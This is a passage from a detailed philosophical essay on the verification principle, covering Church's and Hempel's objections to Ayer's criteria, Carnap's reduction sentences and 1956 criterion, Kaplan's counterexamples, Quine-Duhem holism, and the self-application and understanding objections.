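2. Suppose that the compound and *S* are both true. *S* makes the right-hand side false, so the left-hand side is true, and therefore O₂ is true. If the compound alone does not entail O₂, then *S* is indirectly verifiable.
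3. Suppose instead that the compound alone does entail O₂. An "or" sentence entails only what each of its sides entails, so O₃ ∧ ¬*S* entails O₂. O₃ alone does not. So ¬*S*, with the help of O₃, entails an observation sentence that O₃ alone does not entail, and ¬*S* is directly verifiable.

Either *S* or its denial is therefore meaningful. Since a meaningful sentence cannot have a meaningless denial, *S* is meaningful in both cases.

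Let O₁ be "the towel is wet", O₂ "the apple is red", O₃ "the kettle is hot", and *S* "the absolute is perfect". The compound becomes "Either the towel is not wet and the apple is red, or the kettle is hot and the absolute is not perfect." Someone who accepts this and finds that the towel is wet can conclude that the kettle is hot, and can touch the kettle to check. So the compound is directly verifiable. Suppose also that the absolute is perfect. The second alternative is then false, so the first must be true, and we can again conclude that the apple is red, this time under Ayer's stricter rules.

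The argument stops at line 2 for these sentences. The compound alone does not entail that the apple is red, because the kettle could be hot and the absolute imperfect without the apple being red. "The absolute is perfect" therefore qualifies without any appeal to its denial. Line 3 matters only for sentences whose denials already have observable consequences, and no empiricist wanted to exclude those sentences. One example is "the kettle is hot and the apple is not red". Anyone who denies it and finds that the kettle is hot can conclude that the apple is red.

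Hempel reported Church's result as showing that "either *S* or its denial" is verifiable. *Ayer on the criterion of verifiability*, following the philosopher Scott Soames, draws the stronger conclusion that *S* is always verifiable, because the denial of a directly verifiable statement is always indirectly verifiable. The notes do not prove this last claim, but a short argument does. In the case that line 3 covers, ¬*S* and O₃ together entail O₂. If *X* is an observation sentence that ¬*S* does not entail, then the new sentence "¬*S*, or both O₂ and *X*" is directly verifiable, because together with O₃ it entails O₂. *S* and the new sentence together entail *X*, which the new sentence does not entail alone, so *S* is indirectly verifiable.

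No scientist would use Church's compound as a premise, but Ayer would have to say what disqualifies it. He can hardly forbid "or", since an electrician may reasonably suppose that either the fuse has blown or the switch is broken. Nor can he object that nobody believes the compound, because people often test premises they do not believe by working out what would follow from them. Kaplan, an American philosopher of language, later remarked that recent versions of the empiricist thesis were precise enough for others to prove what follows from them. Earlier slogans about meaning and verification had been too vague to refute in this way.

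According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ayer still believed that evidence and meaning are closely connected, but thought that a foolproof criterion would require an account of confirmation that nobody had yet given.

### The attachment problem

Hempel had a simpler objection to the 1946 criterion. Let *S* be any testable sentence and *N* any sentence that the criterion ought to exclude. Whatever follows from *S* and some auxiliary premises also follows from "*S* and *N*" and the same premises, because adding a premise never invalidates a deduction. So any test of "all swans are white" also counts as a test of "all swans are white and the absolute is perfect".

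Conclusive verification has the same weakness with "or" in place of "and". Any observation sentences that entail *S* also entail "*S* or *N*". Observing that the towel is wet therefore conclusively verifies "the towel is wet or the absolute is perfect". Hempel expected every criterion of this general kind to admit either all such "and" sentences or all such "or" sentences.

*Ayer on the criterion of verifiability* gives one reason why it is unstable for an empiricist to call a sentence that is half about swans meaningful, on the ground that it has some connection with experience, while insisting that *N* on its own is not. Suppose that "this is red and the absolute is lazy" is meaningful, and so either true or false, and that the thing in question is red. If the whole sentence is true, the absolute is lazy. If it is false, its second half must be false, since its first half is true, so the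 absolute is not lazy. Either way, "the absolute is lazy" is true or false, which makes it meaningful by the empiricist's own account. The empiricist could reply that a whole sentence may be true or false even though one of its parts is neither, but would then have to explain how "and" works in such sentences.

Another argument, which does not refer to truth, starts from the fact that any sentence *N* is logically equivalent to "(*O* and *N*) or (not-*O* and *N*)", where *O* is an observation sentence. For instance, "The absolute is perfect" is equivalent to "either the towel is wet and the absolute is perfect, or the towel is not wet and the absolute is perfect". Each half joins *N* to something observable, so a criterion with the attachment problem admits both halves. If joining two meaningful sentences with "or" always makes a meaningful sentence, the criterion admits the whole. If logically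 equivalent sentences also always have the same status, it admits *N* too.

Anyone who wants a criterion that excludes *N* must therefore refuse to count *N* combined with a testable sentence as meaningful, allow "or" to turn meaningful sentences into a meaningless one, or let equivalent sentences differ in meaningfulness. None of these is obviously impossible, but each has a drawback, and it is useful to ask which of them a later repair accepts.

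### Later repairs

Philosophers kept trying for decades. In 1988 the American philosopher David Lewis described the history as one of punctures and patches, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the British philosopher Crispin Wright's 1986 and 1989 papers for further attacks and adjustments. Gemes argues that repeated failures, even by people as able as Carnap, Hempel and Ayer, do not prove that success is impossible. His point is fair, and it also applies to the argument about equivalent sentences, which leaves three ways to escape it.

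Lewis approached the problem by asking when a statement is partly about observation. On his account, a statement is wholly about observation if its truth never varies between two possible worlds that are alike in everything observable. "The towel is wet" meets this condition, but "the absolute is perfect" does not. Being partly about observation is harder to define. One natural answer is that a statement is partly about observation if it entails some synthetic statement that is wholly about observation. "The towel is wet and the absolute is perfect" then counts as partly about observation, which seems right, since its first half is about something observable.

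The philosopher Sebastian Lutz is the most optimistic recent writer on the subject. In his dissertation, *Criteria of Empirical Significance* (2012), he proved that one of Lewis's criteria is equivalent to one that the Polish logician Marian Przełęcki had published in 1974. In a later paper, *Criteria of Empirical Significance: A Success Story* (2013), he argues that criteria due to Ayer, Popper, Przełęcki, Lewis and others fit together into a coherent whole. If people who started from different places arrived at closely related definitions, that is some reason to think they were describing a real distinction.

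Lutz (2010) suggests in *On Sober's Criterion of Contrastive Testability* that a sentence is empirically significant if it is not empirically equivalent to a tautology. A tautology rules out no observation, so a sentence is significant, roughly, if it rules some observation out. "The absolute is perfect" rules out no observation, so it is not significant. Neither Hempel's premise about the apple nor Church's compound can make it significant, provided that scientists fix any auxiliary premises beforehand instead of inventing them to suit the sentence under test. Gemes similarly leaves room for a criterion that sorts hypotheses by whether they have observable consequences within some wider background theory.

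This does stop the criterion from admitting everything, but it makes a statement's significance depend on the background theory. "The absolute is perfect" will be significant for someone whose accepted theory already links the absolute to the colours of apples. An empiricist can accept this, because anyone can test that person's metaphysics by looking at an apple.

The test has a more serious limitation as a criterion of *meaning*. "The towel is wet and the absolute is perfect" rules out a dry towel, so it is significant. Its denial, "either the towel is not wet or the absolute is not perfect", rules out no observation, because even a wet towel is compatible with it if the absolute is imperfect. So the denial is not significant. The same asymmetry between a sentence and its denial was the most damaging objection to conclusive verification.

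Counting a sentence as significant whenever either it or its denial rules out some observation would restore the balance, but two significant sentences could then combine into one that is not. This is the second of the three drawbacks. For example, "the towel is wet if and only if the absolute is perfect" is equivalent to joining two sentences with "or": "the towel is wet and the absolute is perfect" and "the towel is not wet and the absolute is not perfect". Both of these are significant, but neither the combined sentence nor its denial rules out any observation.

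Neither result is a fault if the aim is only to identify which sentences have observable content, just as the objection about denial did little harm to Popper for the same reason. Gemes deliberately limits himself to this narrower aim and does not try to separate the meaningful from the meaningless. Lutz's criterion seems to me defensible for that aim.

 It does not give Carnap and Ayer what they wanted, which was a proof that the metaphysician has made no claim at all.

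Elliott Sober, an American philosopher of science, proposed a criterion he calls contrastive testability as an improvement on falsifiability and other earlier criteria. Lutz argues that it admits almost any theory because its restrictions on auxiliary assumptions are too weak. Berlin and Church found the same fault in Ayer's two definitions. In his dissertation, Lutz also argues that Sober's definition makes intelligent design testable in certain circumstances. More than once he heard the reply that "one would not say that" intelligent design had been tested in such a case. He rejects this reply because he considers the ordinary notion of testability too unclear to settle the matter.

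The remaining solution is to count a compound sentence as meaningful only if each of its component sentences has qualified independently, and to hold auxiliary premises to the same condition. "All swans are white and the absolute is perfect" then fails because of its second half. The premise about the apple and Church's compound fail too, since each contains *N*, the sentence it is supposed to help qualify. Equivalent sentences will sometimes differ in status, because anyone can rewrite "the towel is wet" as a longer sentence that mentions the absolute. That seems tolerable if the longer sentence does contain nonsense.

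But the rule also excludes the premise "if this bar is magnetic, the iron filings beside it will move towards it" when the statement under test is "this bar is magnetic". The physicist may keep this premise only if it is analytic, which requires the connection between magnetism and moving filings to be part of what "magnetic" means. The same would hold for every scientific word that names nothing directly observable. In 1950 Hempel gave up on tests for single sentences and turned to the vocabulary used in them. He found that words like "magnetic" are much harder to define by observation than this example suggests.

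## Theoretical terms and the shift from sentences to whole theories

The word "soluble" looks as though observation could define it completely: a thing is soluble in water if it dissolves whenever it is in water. In *Testability and Meaning*, Carnap wrote this definition in logical notation and showed that it gives the wrong result. With *Wxt* for "*x* is in water at time *t*" and *Dxt* for "*x* dissolves at time *t*", it reads:

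*x* is soluble ↔ ∀*t*(*Wxt* → *Dxt*)

Carnap imagined that he had completely burnt a wooden match the day before. The match never touched water and now never can. In standard logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its "if" clause is false, so it is true of the match at every moment that if it is in water, it dissolves. Defining "soluble" as "dissolves whenever it is in water" therefore makes the match soluble, although wood does not dissolve in water. The same goes for any stone that never touches water.

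If the definition also required a soluble thing to have been in water at some time, a sugar lump that burned up without ever getting wet would be insoluble. A more natural repair is to say that a soluble thing *would* dissolve if someone put it in water. But Carnap had restricted his language to connectives such as "and" and "not", where the truth of the whole depends only on the truth of the parts. The truth of a "would" sentence depends on more than that, and logicians of the 1930s had no agreed account of what makes such sentences true.

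### Reduction sentences

Carnap's solution was to give up defining the word and to state only how to apply it when the test takes place:

∀*x*∀*t*(*Wxt* → (*x* is soluble ↔ *Dxt*))

If something is in water at any time, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves at that time. Carnap called this a reduction sentence. It leaves open whether a match that was never in water is soluble.

Scientists can narrow the gap by adding laws. If pieces of the same substance are always either all soluble or all insoluble, the match is insoluble, because other pieces of wood have failed to dissolve. Neither word applies yet to a substance that nobody has ever put in water. Carnap thought this suited the way scientists work, because a chemist who learns more can add a new reduction sentence and keep the old ones. A definition settles every case at once, so he might have to revoke it.

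Most scientific words need several reduction sentences. A physicist can measure an electric current by the heat in the wire, the movement of a magnetic needle, or the amount of silver the current deposits from a solution. A single reduction sentence of the kind Carnap gave for "soluble" makes no factual claim, because it only specifies how to use a new word. But the sentences about the needle and the silver together imply that a certain movement of the needle always goes with a certain amount of silver per minute, and an experiment could refute that. If it did, we could not decide by logic alone which of the two sentences to give up.

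The problem of the burnt match also arises in Carnap's earlier philosophy. In 1928 he believed that one could translate every scientific sentence into sentences about perceptions. On that view, "there is a round black table in my room" means that anyone who is in the room and looks in the right direction has a certain visual perception, that anyone who reaches out has a certain sensation of touch, and so on. If the room contains neither a table nor an observer, all the sentences about perception are true, because nobody is there to look or reach, but the sentence about the table is false.

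Carnap concluded that translation fails even for tables, and more obviously for electrons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* describes his acceptance of theoretical terms as the rejection of an essential tenet of early logical empiricism. (A theoretical term is a word, such as "electron", that names nothing directly observable and gets its use from a theory.)

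### Confirmable and testable

Carnap no longer required translation, but he still required some connection with observation. He called a sentence confirmable if we know what observations would support it, and testable if we also know how to set up the conditions for making those observations. "This liquid has a temperature of 100°C" is testable, because anyone can put a mercury thermometer in the liquid and read the scale. "This bird falls silent during a total eclipse" is confirmable but not testable, because people near the bird during an eclipse could listen, but nobody can produce an eclipse. Carnap had made a similar distinction in 1928 with his example of the terrifying shade of red.

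Each requirement has a strict form, which excludes unrestricted uses of "all" and "some", and a liberal form, which allows them. Carnap preferred the most permissive of the four combinations, which requires every synthetic sentence to be confirmable, if only incompletely. He thought this was enough to exclude metaphysics that goes beyond all experience, though by then he offered the requirement as a proposal about the language of science.

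Carnap argued that the one observable term "solid" would be a sufficient basis for the language of physics. He reasoned that a physicist who was both blind and deaf could determine every physical property by touch if his instruments had raised dials. Such a physicist could find the colour of a light, for example, with a spectroscope whose pointer he could feel. As Carnap stressed, this is not a truth of logic, because it depends on the laws that connect colours with the movements of pointers. Which observations bear on a word therefore depends in part on the physics one accepts.

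### Hempel's empiricist language

In 1950 Hempel considered a criterion that avoids most of the objections to Ayer's. Under it, a sentence is cognitively meaningful if and only if one can translate it into an empiricist language. The vocabulary of such a language consists of the words of logic, words for observable properties, and any words definable from these. The language contains "all" and "some", so "every substance has a solvent" is meaningful, and it contains "not", so the denial of a meaningful sentence is always meaningful. It has no word for the absolute, so it cannot express the premise about the apple or the compound in Church's proof.

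"Soluble" would not belong to this language either. Hempel considered enlarging the language with reduction sentences, but he thought that physics needed still more. For example, physicists allow a length in centimetres to be any positive real number, including √2, but no observation could distinguish √2 from a number that agrees with it to a hundred decimal places. Even with perfect eyesight, nobody could give every possible length its own observational criterion, because a language has at most as many expressions as there are whole numbers, and there are more real numbers than whole numbers. Physicists instead introduce words like "length" and "electron" together, as parts of a theory, and connect only some of the theory's sentences with observation.

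An empiricist language adequate for physics must therefore admit words that get their use from a theory, but metaphysicians can also construct theories. Suppose one adds "a thing is absolute if and only if it is perfect" to the whole of accepted physics. The enlarged theory predicts everything that physics predicts. If belonging to a theory with observable consequences is enough to admit a word, "absolute" must be admitted too. This is the attachment problem again, with physics in place of the sentence about swans. Kaplan, in *Significance and Analyticity*, described the empiricist's task as toeing the "fine line between the electron and the absolute".

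In a 1951 paper, Hempel next proposed looking for isolated sentences, which one can delete from a theory without losing any predictions or explanations of observable events. The addition about the absolute is isolated. But the metaphysician can combine it with a law in a single sentence, "all copper conducts electricity, and a thing is absolute if and only if it is perfect." Deleting that sentence loses predictions, so whether a theory contains isolated sentences depends on how its author has divided it into sentences.

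### Carnap's criterion of 1956

In *The Methodological Character of Theoretical Concepts* (1956), Carnap tried to distinguish significant words from meaningless ones, instead of doing so for sentences. According to Surovell's *Empirical Significance, Predictive Power, and Explication*, the guiding idea was that a word is significant if it occurs in a sentence that makes a difference to the prediction of an observable event. Carnap assumed that scientists have already stated both their theory, *T*, which uses only theoretical words, and their correspondence rules, *C*, which connect theoretical words with observable ones.

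1. Take a theoretical word *M* and the set *K* of theoretical words that have already qualified. At the beginning *K* is empty.
2. Find a sentence *S*ᴍ whose only non-logical word is *M*, and a sentence *S*ᴋ whose only non-logical words, if it has any, belong to *K*.
3. Check that *S*ᴍ, *S*ᴋ, *T* and *C* are consistent with one another.
4. Check that together they entail some observation sentence which *S*ᴋ, *T* and *C* do not entail without *S*ᴍ.
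5. If they do, *M* is significant. Add it to *K* and go on to another word.

A sentence is significant if it is grammatical and every theoretical word in it has qualified.

Suppose that *C* contains two rules: whatever is magnetized attracts iron filings, and whatever is charged gives off sparks. Together with *T* and *C*, "everything is magnetized" entails "everything attracts iron filings". *T* and *C* alone do not entail this, so "magnetized" qualifies, even though the sentence used to test it is false. "Charged" qualifies in the same way. Suppose also that *T* contains the postulate that a thing is absolute if and only if it is perfect, and that neither word occurs anywhere else. Then no sentence about the absolute makes a difference to any observation, so both words fail. Church's compound does not change this result, because a sentence can qualify only if its words already do.

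### Kaplan's counterexamples and the defences

Kaplan found two ways to upset this result. One uses definitions, which ordinarily only abbreviate and so add no empirical content to a theory. Adapted to the example, his definitions are:

- A thing is *d*₁ if and only if it is absolute and something is magnetized.
- A thing is *d*₂ if and only if, if it is absolute, then something is charged.

"Everything is *d*₁" entails that something is magnetized, and therefore that something attracts filings, so *d*₁ qualifies as significant. "Something is *d*₁" entails that something is absolute, and adding "everything is *d*₂" lets us deduce that something is charged and gives off sparks, so *d*₂ qualifies too. Adding "everything is absolute" to "something is *d*₂" again lets us deduce that something gives off sparks, which does not follow without the addition. So "absolute" is significant, and two more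 definitions make "perfect" significant in the same way.

Kaplan conceded that Carnap had applied the criterion only to undefined words, which excludes *d*₁ and *d*₂. But one can add the same two sentences as postulates instead of definitions. By a standard Carnap published in 1958, the enlarged theory seems to have no more empirical content than the original, yet it makes "absolute" significant.

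Kaplan's other method replaces one word with two, so that "charged" becomes "charged₁ and charged₂" throughout the theory. The observable predictions stay the same. But "everything is charged₁" does not entail that anything gives off sparks unless we also know that something is charged₂. Each word can qualify as significant only after the other does, so neither qualifies. By splitting enough words this way, with "or" in some places and "and" in others, Kaplan turned a theory with several significant words into one with none. He called this "deoccamization", since it multiplies entities in defiance of Ockham's razor. He presented both results at a meeting in December 1959, where Carnap began to develop a different approach.

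Richard Creath repaired the criterion in 1976 by letting words qualify as meaningful in groups. According to Surovell, a group qualifies if sentences using its words make a new observable prediction possible and no smaller part of the group could do so. "Charged₁" and "charged₂" now qualify together, but "absolute" cannot be added to their group because the pair suffices without it. For a defined word, Creath also requires that every word in its definition has qualified. This solves the problem with Kaplan's sentences when they are definitions, but not when they are added as postulates, because *d*₁ then counts as undefined and can qualify on its own.

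James Justus argued in 2014 that philosophers had abandoned the search for a criterion of meaningfulness too early. He thought they had concentrated on the failures of Ayer's criteria, and that criticisms of later criteria gave little support for such general pessimism. He also asked why a criterion should have to give the same verdict after someone splits a word in two. The question is fair for "charged₁", since a physicist who met two words that always occurred together would want to know what each contributed. His objection is less persuasive when the splitting leaves a successful theory with no significant theoretical words.

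Peter Achinstein had raised a different difficulty in 1968. Let *S* be a sentence whose only theoretical word is *M*, and let *O* be an observation sentence. "*S*, and if *S* then *O*" is logically equivalent to "*S* and *O*". If *S* is a postulate and "if *S* then *O*" is a correspondence rule, *M* can count as meaningful because it helps to entail *O*. If the scientist asserts *S* and *O* separately, *M* isn't needed to derive *O*. Gerhard Schurz replied that *M* should fail in both cases, because theoretical words are justified by unifying many observations, and a theory this small could just list its one consequence. Surovell thinks one can combine Schurz's requirement with Creath's, but objects to both that scientists may keep a word that adds no predictions because it shortens their calculations. A criterion based only on predictive power would exclude such a word.

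Lutz (2017), in *Carnap on empirical significance*, judges all such tests of words less favourably. He calls both the method of reduction sentences and the 1956 criterion "almost trivial", and finds no clear relation between whether a word passes them and whether the sentences containing it are significant. He thinks Carnap succeeded with criteria for sentences, partly through a device from his later work. Carnap separated a theory's empirical content from its conventions by replacing each theoretical word with "some property". The postulate about the absolute becomes "there are two properties such that a thing has one if and only if it has the other", which is trivially true. The postulate therefore contains only a convention about the words "absolute" and "perfect", so it is analytic. On Lutz's account, Carnap's successful criterion makes metaphysical sentences true by convention and uninformative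 about the world, rather than meaningless.

### Testing theories as wholes

All these criteria assume that one can ask what a particular word or sentence contributes to a prediction. The French physicist Pierre Duhem had argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that experiments never test a physical hypothesis in isolation. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended this to every kind of statement and drew a conclusion about meaning. Hempel, too, wrote in the early 1950s that a single sentence of a scientific theory does not usually entail any observation sentence. Their combined argument has six steps:

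1. A scientific hypothesis entails an observation sentence only together with auxiliary premises.
2. If the observation turns out differently, at least one of the premises is false, but logic does not determine which.
3. Experience therefore tests the hypothesis and its auxiliary premises together.
4. Scientists can test the auxiliary premises only with the help of still others, so the body of statements under test eventually includes the whole of science, even logic and mathematics.
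5. The empirical meaning of a statement consists in what experience would count for or against it.
6. Single statements therefore have no empirical meaning of their own, and only the whole body has any.

Uranus illustrates the difficulty of deciding which assumption to blame when a prediction fails. Astronomers in the early nineteenth century predicted its path from Newton's laws, the masses of the Sun and the known planets, past observations, and the assumption that no other large body was disturbing it. Uranus strayed from the predicted path. Alexis Bouvard, who had compiled tables of its motion, suspected errors in the older observations. George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, suspected that Newton's law of gravitation might not hold exactly at such distances. Le Verrier blamed an undiscovered planet, and observers found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also departed from prediction,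 Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, but nobody found it. Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 with a new theory of gravitation.

Duhem claimed only that experiments in physics test groups of hypotheses, and the history of the two planets supports him. Quine's extension to the whole of science is harder to accept. An astronomer can check a telescope by pointing it at a distant church tower, without assuming anything about Uranus, and scientists usually find the faulty premise through checks like this. Quine later allowed that a large enough group of statements can be tested against experience without the rest of science. He also held that rival theories can fit all the same observations, but this does not follow from the fact that scientists test premises together.

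The step about empirical meaning is a version of the verification theory of meaning. Someone who rejects that theory can agree that experience tests statements together and still hold that each statement has its own meaning. Quine kept the connection between meaning and evidence but dropped the assumption that each statement has its own evidence. He therefore changed what verificationism applies to more than he refuted it. The change still undermines attempts to exclude metaphysics, because "the absolute is perfect" can be part of a body of statements that experience tests.

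Quine's argument also threatened the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements, on which the verification principle depends. If we can give up any statement when a prediction fails, and can keep any statement by changing others, then we cannot define an analytic statement simply as one that no experience could lead us to abandon.

### Carnap's reply

Carnap also held that a test ultimately applies to the whole system of physics, and had said so in *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934), with a reference to Duhem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* lists Quine's critique of Carnap's supposed "reductionism" among the issues that have clouded the reception of Carnap's ideas. But Quine knew that Carnap had given up translating sentences into reports of experience. He still objected to the belief that each statement, taken by itself, has its own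 confirming and disconfirming experiences.

The 1956 criterion does not depend on that belief. It measures a word's contribution by comparing what follows from *T* and *C* with and without a sentence containing the word. Similarly, a mechanic who can test an engine only as a whole can still remove one part and see whether the engine runs differently. So Carnap could consistently hold that experience tests the theory as a whole and that some of its words contribute nothing to what follows from it.

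Carnap replied in 1963 that scientists can respond to a failed prediction in two ways. They may change their minds about a synthetic statement, such as the claim that no planet lies beyond Uranus, or they may change the rules of their language, which is more radical and rare. Both can be reasonable responses to experience, so an analytic statement has to be true by the rules of the language in use, but it need not be safe from revision.

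This reply works for a language whose rules and postulates someone has written down. Scientists seldom provide such a list, and Achinstein's example shows that two lists with the same logical consequences can lead to different verdicts about a word. Quine could reasonably ask what makes one list the correct account of a theory that physicists use.

### Support by degrees

Hempel responded to the same difficulties by giving up the search for a sharp line between meaningful and meaningless sentences. In 1951 he concluded that cognitive significance belongs to systems of statements and comes in degrees. Systems range from those that use only observation words, through theories that rely heavily on words like "electron", to those with hardly any bearing on what anyone could observe. He suggested comparing them by how precisely they and their links with observation are stated, how much they explain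 and predict, how simple they are, and how well evidence has confirmed them. An empiricist can still say on these grounds that a theory of the absolute is much worse than physics, but can no longer say that the metaphysician has made no claim at all.

In 1936 Carnap already treated the confirmation of ordinary statements as a matter of degree. He argued that observation cannot conclusively verify even "there is a white sheet of paper on this table", because one can derive an unlimited number of predictions from it. One could look again, feel the sheet or test it chemically, but in practice people stop after a few checks. Carnap said that accepting a statement therefore always involves a decision as well as observations, though here the observations leave almost no room for choice.

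Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science who led the Berlin group of logical empiricists, built a theory of meaning on support of this kind. By 1938 he held that a statement is meaningful if we can determine how probable it is, and that two statements have the same meaning if every possible observation would give them the same probability. He imagined people who live inside an enormous cube with translucent walls and see only the shadows of birds flying outside. A strict positivist among them says that talk of birds is only a way of talking about shadows. Reichenbach disagreed, because when a shadow on the ceiling and a shadow on a side wall always move together, it becomes probable that one unseen object causes both. The statement about birds therefore differs in probability, and so in meaning, from a statement about shadows alone.

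Carnap doubted that Reichenbach could assign probabilities to hypotheses. For Reichenbach, a probability was the limit of a relative frequency, like the proportion of sixes in an ever longer series of throws of a die. To assign a probability to a hypothesis such as Newton's law, one would have to place it in a series of related hypotheses and ask how often these turn out true, and Popper had pointed out how hard it is to say which hypotheses belong in the series. Carnap thought it might be better to say only that some statements have more support than others, and to accept that most pairs of statements cannot be compared.

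Many philosophers now treat probabilities as degrees of belief instead, which makes it possible to work out how much to doubt each premise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an astronomer is 95 per cent sure of Newton's law and 60 per cent sure that no further planet exists, and treats the two claims as independent. He then learns only that they cannot both be true. Three possibilities remain. The probability that Newton's law is true and a further planet exists was 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. The probability that the law is false and no further planet exists was 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, and the probability that both claims are false was 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. These add up to 0.43. His confidence in Newton's law should therefore fall only to 0.38/0.43, or about 88 per cent, while his confidence that no further planet exists should fall to 0.03/0.43, or about 7 per cent. His earlier evidence gives him a good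 reason to look for a planet, even though logic alone does not identify the false premise.

Probability also makes the attachment problem less troublesome. Suppose that "all swans are white" and "the absolute is perfect" each start with a probability of 50 per cent and are independent, both before and after swans are observed. If the observations raise the probability of the claim about swans to 80 per cent, the probability that both claims are true rises from 25 to 40 per cent. But "the absolute is perfect" stays at 50 per cent, so all the support went to the claim about swans. Someone who thinks the sentence about the absolute is meaningless will object to giving it any probability, since that means giving it a probability of being true. The rules of probability do not settle this objection, because they apply only to sentences we already accept as capable of being true.

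## Objections to the thesis itself: self-application, understanding and unknowable truths

Even if philosophers had a perfect criterion of testability, one that admitted all of physics and excluded every sentence about the absolute, a critic could still ask why an untestable sentence must be meaningless. Critics raise this question in several arguments against the verification principle, and no better definition of "testable" would answer those arguments.

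### Applying the principle to itself

In 1937 the Cambridge philosopher A. C. Ewing argued that the verification principle is meaningless by its own standard. In steps, the argument is:

1. According to the principle, a statement is cognitively meaningful only if it is analytic or contradictory, or experience could in principle test it.
2. The principle is neither analytic nor contradictory.
3. Experience could not test the principle.
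4. So if the principle is true, it is not cognitively meaningful.
5. A statement that is not cognitively meaningful cannot be true, so the principle is not true.

According to *Verification* (Pelletier and Linsky, 2018), Carnap was already discussing this complaint in 1934, when he reported that critics kept accusing the positivists of cutting off the branch on which they sat. Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher who had studied with Reichenbach, repeated the charge in 1981, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it was his reason for rejecting the whole campaign against metaphysics.

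The claim that the principle is not analytic depends on what "meaningful" ordinarily means. Someone who says that an undetectable god sits in a cloud, and that this statement is meaningful, may be mistaken, but he does not seem to contradict himself as he would if he spoke of a married bachelor. *Verificationism Revisited* also concludes that the principle is not true by virtue of what "meaningful" means, and doubts that sensory experience could confirm or refute the principle.

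An empiricist might dispute the point about experience by treating the principle as a hypothesis about usage. Schlick came close to this when he called his view not a theory but a statement of how people actually assign meaning in everyday life and in science. Researchers can test claims about usage by asking speakers, as Arne Naess, a Norwegian philosopher who visited the Circle, did when he asked people outside philosophy what they meant by "true". But a survey about "meaningful" would probably count against the principle, since many people think they understand religious claims that no experience could test. In that case, the principle would be meaningful by its own standard but false.

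An empiricist also cannot simply forbid statements to apply to themselves. "This sentence is in English" applies to itself and is plainly true. Richman notes in *On the self-reference of a meaning-theory* that logicians have no objection to some self-referential sentences, so self-reference cannot be what is wrong with the sentences that lead to paradox.

### Definitions and proposals

Ayer denied that the principle was a factual claim. In *The Elimination of Metaphysics*, the first chapter of his 1936 book, he said that he derived the limits of meaningful language from the rule that fixes what is literally significant, not from a hypothesis about the human mind. In the second edition he called the principle a definition. A definition is analytic, so the principle would meet its own standard.

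But a definition settles only how its author will use a word. If Ayer defines "meaningful" as "analytic, contradictory or testable", a theologian can agree that his claims about God are not meaningful in Ayer's sense, and then ask whether they are true. Ayer conceded that other people could define the word differently, but he denied that his choice was arbitrary. He thought nobody could understand an untestable statement in the way people ordinarily understand scientific hypotheses and everyday remarks. This claim does not follow from the definition, and it is the part a theologian would dispute.

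Carnap's answer concerns languages with written rules. Suppose some chemists agree on a language *L*, with names for samples and words for properties such as "blue" and "liquid", and require every synthetic sentence of *L* to be confirmable. Since this rule is about the sentences of *L*, they state it in a second language, such as English. The rule does not have to meet its own requirement, because it is not a sentence of *L*, just as the rule that bishops move diagonally is not a move in chess. In the second language the rule counts as analytic, because it is a convention the chemists have adopted.

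Carnap had given part of this answer at a congress in Prague in 1934. Roman Ingarden, a Polish philosopher who had studied under the phenomenologist Edmund Husserl, argued there that sentences about the grammar and meaning of a language are not verifiable, so the positivists had to count their own doctrines as meaningless. Carnap replied that the principle applies only to synthetic sentences, while sentences about the rules of a language are analytic. He admitted that Ingarden's objection worked against Wittgenstein, who had declared such sentences senseless in the *Tractatus*.

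In replying this way, Carnap gives up the claim that most readers took the Circle to be making, that untestable sentences in a language like English are meaningless. English has no list of rules that its speakers agreed to, and people use English to talk about English. Carnap can only describe a language that resembles part of English and excludes those sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he could accept this calmly because he never meant to explain how words acquire meaning.

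A proposal is neither true nor false, so Ewing's argument does not apply to it. But someone who makes a proposal owes his listeners a reason to adopt it. Ayer also eventually fell back on calling the principle a proposal, and Pelletier and Linsky report that he would challenge his questioner to come up with something better. They add that proposals must then have some non-cognitive kind of meaning.

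An empiricist can defend the proposal with testable claims about its results. Schlick's favourite example was Einstein, who asked what it means to say that two distant events happen at the same time and answered with a procedure. If an observer halfway between two lightning strikes sees both flashes together, the strikes were simultaneous for that observer. Observers in relative motion turned out to disagree about which events are simultaneous, which physicists had missed while they took the meaning of the word for granted. This is good evidence that asking for a test can be useful in physics.

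Evidence of this kind matters only to someone who wants those results. Carnap's principle of tolerance allows people to build whatever languages they like as long as they state the rules clearly. A theologian may therefore build a language with a word for an undetectable god. Carnap can point out that chemists do better without such words, but the theologian has a different purpose.

### Understanding a sentence before verifying it

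Pelletier and Linsky consider how someone might verify the sentence "that colourful butterfly used to be an ugly brown pupa". He could trace the insect's history, or rely on what biologists know about butterflies. He would not study the colour of a nearby wall, or wait to see whether the butterfly turned into a hummingbird. He knows which observations to ignore because he already understands the sentence. This suggests an argument against the verification theory of meaning:

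1. A person has to understand a sentence before he can work out what would verify it.
2. To understand a sentence is to know what it means.
3. So a person has to know what a sentence means before he can work out what would verify it.
4. If the meaning were the method of verification, nobody could know the meaning before knowing the method.
5. So the meaning is not the method of verification.

Berlin stated the argument most clearly, a few pages before raising the logical objection that led Ayer to rewrite his criterion. Ayer seems never to have answered this argument. Pelletier and Linsky found versions of it in Ingarden's paper and in a 1934 article by the British philosopher Margaret MacDonald. They say it then almost vanished from discussions of verification, so that a textbook author many decades later thought he had invented it.

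Schlick agreed that nobody can start verifying a sentence before knowing what it means, but he denied that knowing its meaning is a separate, earlier piece of knowledge from knowing how to verify it. On his view, to understand a sentence is to know in which circumstances it would be true and in which it would be false, and someone who knows that already knows what would verify it. He thought people overlook this because they mistake familiarity with the words for understanding. If a friend asked to go to a country where the sky is three times as blue as in England, Schlick would know every word but not what to look for. The friend could give the request a meaning by saying which measurable condition of the sky he had in mind.

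Berlin gave much the same reply on behalf of the positivists. Pelletier and Linsky object that a person must understand a sentence before he can pick out the relevant circumstances. Schlick would agree that picking them out requires understanding the sentence but deny that the understanding comes first, so this objection mostly repeats the original argument.

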